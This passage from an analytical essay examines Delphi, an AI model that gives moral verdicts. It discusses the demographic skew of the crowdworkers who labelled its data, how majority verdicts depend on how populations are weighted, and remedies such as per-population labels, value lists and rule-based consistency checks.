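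Rawls also wanted his judges to decide particular cases and leave the philosopher to find the principles, whereas Social Chemistry's workers wrote the general rules themselves. He wanted the principles written down so that anyone could apply them and check whether they gave the judges' verdicts. Delphi gives verdicts on new cases, but any principles behind them are implicit in its 11 billion parameters rather than written down.

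Having several people judge each item can even out random, careless mistakes, but most of the rules had only one writer. Training on many similar rules would still even out some of these mistakes, though it can't remove an assumption that nearly all the writers share. Jiang and colleagues accept this point and say that Rawls anticipated it, because he later changed his method.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the revised method reflective equilibrium. A person compares their judgments about cases with general principles and adjusts either one until they fit. For example, someone might think that parents should treat their children equally and also that the eldest son should inherit the family home. They could give up the inheritance custom or refine the principle to allow for the son's duty to look after his parents. Jiang and colleagues describe this as working "from both ends"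 and say that Delphi supplies only the judgments.

Reflective equilibrium can correct a skewed starting point, but only where something conflicts with it. If all the judgments and principles come from people who take for granted that adults should live independently of their parents, nothing will prompt them to question it. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected more generally that making beliefs consistent gives nobody a reason to hold them if they had no support to begin with. Judgments from other societies would at least introduce more conflicts, so a broad sample is valuable even to someone who doesn't think majority opinion determines morality.

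### Where a judgment comes from and whether it is true

None of these criticisms shows that any of Delphi's verdicts is false. For example, Delphi's answer is that torturing a cat in secret is cruel. That is true whoever wrote the rules behind the answer, and it would be a fallacy to reject it because the writers were mostly white Americans.

Where a judgment comes from can still affect how much confidence it deserves. Suppose the same project, run in an Indian city, would have produced the opposite rule about whether an adult may cut contact with tiresome parents, and there is no reason to think either group understands the question better. Then the American rule's presence in the dataset is hardly any evidence that it is right. The skew therefore reduces confidence mainly in verdicts on which populations disagree.

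Jiang and colleagues argue in the preprint that their method is useful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If such truths exist, refining ordinary people's judgments may gradually lead to them, as science grew out of ordinary observation. If morality is only constructed from human beliefs, the method can still give a "broadly representative" picture of beliefs many people share.

The skew is a serious objection to the second defence. If the aim is to describe shared beliefs, the judges have to be typical of the people whose beliefs the model describes, and 137 workers in the United States are not typical of humanity. The skew is only an indirect objection to the first defence, because judges used to discover moral truths have to be good at judging but don't have to be typical.

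Even a perfectly representative crowd could give wrong verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions. It would repeat their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so it would not be good at mathematics. They argue that Delphi similarly models common moral intuitions but lacks the competence needed for moral reasoning.

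The analogy has a weakness, because moral philosophers usually can't prove that an answer is wrong, as mathematicians can. Three of the same researchers, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer. The two positions are compatible if some moral answers are plainly mistaken while several others are reasonable.

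That suggests testing a moral verdict differently, by whether it falls within the range of reasonable answers. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels, while only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it didn't match one. On the second kind of test, "it's rude" could be a good answer about a guest who arrives an hour late, despite its American origin, but it would be a mistake to give it as the only answer.

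Some of Delphi's worst answers would fail either test, and its labellers' demographics don't explain them. Jiang and colleagues report that it classed torturing a cat as okay "if others don't see it" and genocide as okay "if it creates jobs". It also classed practising the drums as acceptable at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Presumably no population holds these views. Errors like these would be a good reason not to rely on Delphi for moral advice even if its labellers had perfectly represented humanity.

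### Would a global sample settle it?

Asking a wider range of people would help correct a skewed sample, but it wouldn't make a single verdict neutral. Suppose two populations disagree about whether it is rude to refuse a cousin a loan. Population A has 300 million people, and 30% of them call it rude. Population B has 1,400 million, and 65% of them do. The table shows what happens if a model always gives the majority's answer.

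| Whose answers count | Share who call it rude | Model's verdict | People who disagree with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 30% | Not rude | 1,000 million |
| Everyone's equally | 59% | Rude | 700 million |
| A's and B's as two equal halves | 47.5% | Not rude | 1,000 million |

Counting everyone equally reduces the number of people who disagree with the model by 300 million, to 700 million. But 210 million of them live in A, where most people now disagree with the model about their own manners. Giving the two populations equal weight reverses the model's judgment again. Both methods have respectable precedents, since elections usually count people equally and the United Nations General Assembly gives every country one vote. Whoever builds the dataset has to choose between them, which is also a value choice.

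A global majority could also be more prejudiced than the original workers, and might well be less tolerant of gay people, for example. In that case a more representative model would treat some users worse, and researchers would have to decide whether to correct it.

Even if a global sample isn't neutral, there is still a good argument for using one. If people in B have to live with a model's verdicts, it is fairer to ask them than to ignore them, even if the majority then outvotes some of them. But questions like the one about the loan don't need one answer for everybody. Unlike a law, which has to apply to everyone under it, customs about lending to relatives can differ between A and B. If the model answered "not rude" in A and "rude" in B, 580 million people would disagree, fewer than with any single verdict.

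### What each remedy would fix

The easiest remedy is to describe the system more narrowly, as the 2025 article does. This corrects the claim but leaves Delphi's answers unchanged, so it helps only people who read the description, and most of the demo's visitors probably never opened the paper. An answer such as "the US workers who labelled our data would probably call this rude" would be clumsier but much more informative, though it wouldn't show how many of those workers would disagree.

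A more ambitious remedy is to collect separate labels from each population and let the model answer for whichever one the user asks about. Jiang and colleagues suggest something like this in the preprint. They note that judgments from particular countries or from the whole world would give different pictures of what people share, and they leave the choice between universal and local standards to society. Separate labels would address the skew most directly because they would show where Americans and other people disagree.

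Researchers would need answers from about 96 people to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of a population that agrees with a rule. Doing this for all 292,000 rules in the dataset, in each of nine cultural spheres, would take roughly 250 million ratings. Doing it in the same nine spheres for only the 400 rules that already have 50 labellers each would take about 346,000.

Researchers would also have to decide which groups to separate. Country seems a reasonable starting point for etiquette, since customs vary with place. Age, race and education are less promising, because they predict little about what an individual will say, and a model that answers "as" a member of a group may exaggerate the group's views. It is also unclear how well users can steer existing models from one moral outlook to another, and only 13 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested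 this.

Other systems avoid the problem of a single verdict by listing several considerations. *Value Kaleidoscope*, a project by Taylor Sorensen, Liwei Jiang and colleagues, trained a model to list the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation and classify each one as supporting or opposing the action. For a lie that spares a friend's feelings, it might list honesty as opposing the lie and kindness as supporting it. Users from different cultures could then weigh these for themselves.

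Listing the values at stake in a question is a good way to show that it has more than one side, but the list can hide a skew as well as reveal one. GPT-4 wrote the values in the project's training data, so the list depends on what GPT-4 tends to mention. If it includes a daughter's autonomy but omits her duty to her parents, it leaves out what some users care about most. Even a list that includes every value a user cares about may not show how much weight the people around that user give to each.

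Jiang and colleagues built two modified versions of Delphi that add what they call top-down constraints, meaning guidance from principles chosen in advance. One of them, Delphi+, was trained on additional corrected queries from the public demo. To measure the effect of this training, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted each statement the model did not agree with as evidence of bias.

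Delphi failed on 1.30% of these statements and Delphi+ on 0.68%. For descriptions of social and economic status, such as "homeless people", failures fell from 6.07% to 2.02%. For religion they rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, though both figures are tiny. Delphi+ is somewhat less prejudiced on this test. But the test measures whether the model grants the same rights to everyone, and a model could pass it and still misjudge table manners in most of the world. The researchers also kept conflicting corrections from different workers in the training data to accommodate different views, but Delphi+ still gives a single answer.

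The other version is a hybrid system that checks Delphi's verdicts against one another and against Gert's ten rules. It splits an event into parts, rewrites it in other words and has Delphi judge each version. A separate model then infers likely causes and effects, such as someone dying, and the system uses these to apply the rules. Finally, it looks for contradictions among all these judgments and decides which ones to keep by maximising a score:

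$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} x_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system keeps judgment $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the judgment's weight. $E$ is the set of contradictory pairs. Each pair adds a point ($x_{ij} = 1$) only if the system drops at least one of the two judgments. Delphi's verdicts on the original event and its rewordings have a weight of 3, and all other judgments have a weight of 1. The final answer is the majority verdict among the judgments the system keeps.

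Delphi's verdict on "mass genocide for greater good", for example, was neutral. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose that this verdict contradicts Delphi's negative verdict on a rewording and six negative judgments from the rules. Keeping all eight judgments scores 12, with 3 points for each Delphi verdict and 1 for each judgment from the rules. Dropping the neutral verdict scores 16, because it loses 3 points but gains 1 for each of the seven contradictions it removes, so the system drops that verdict and returns a negative answer.

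Jiang and colleagues report that the hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged queries and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The hybrid seems a reasonable way to catch answers almost anyone would reject, but it would do little to improve cultural fit. Eating with the left hand in India doesn't kill, hurt or deceive anyone, so it probably breaks none of Gert's rules. Delphi would probably label the reworded versions normal too, and the system would keep the wrong answer because there would be no contradiction to resolve. The researchers say that other rules could replace Gert's. A rule about respecting local customs might help, but someone would still have to specify those customs.
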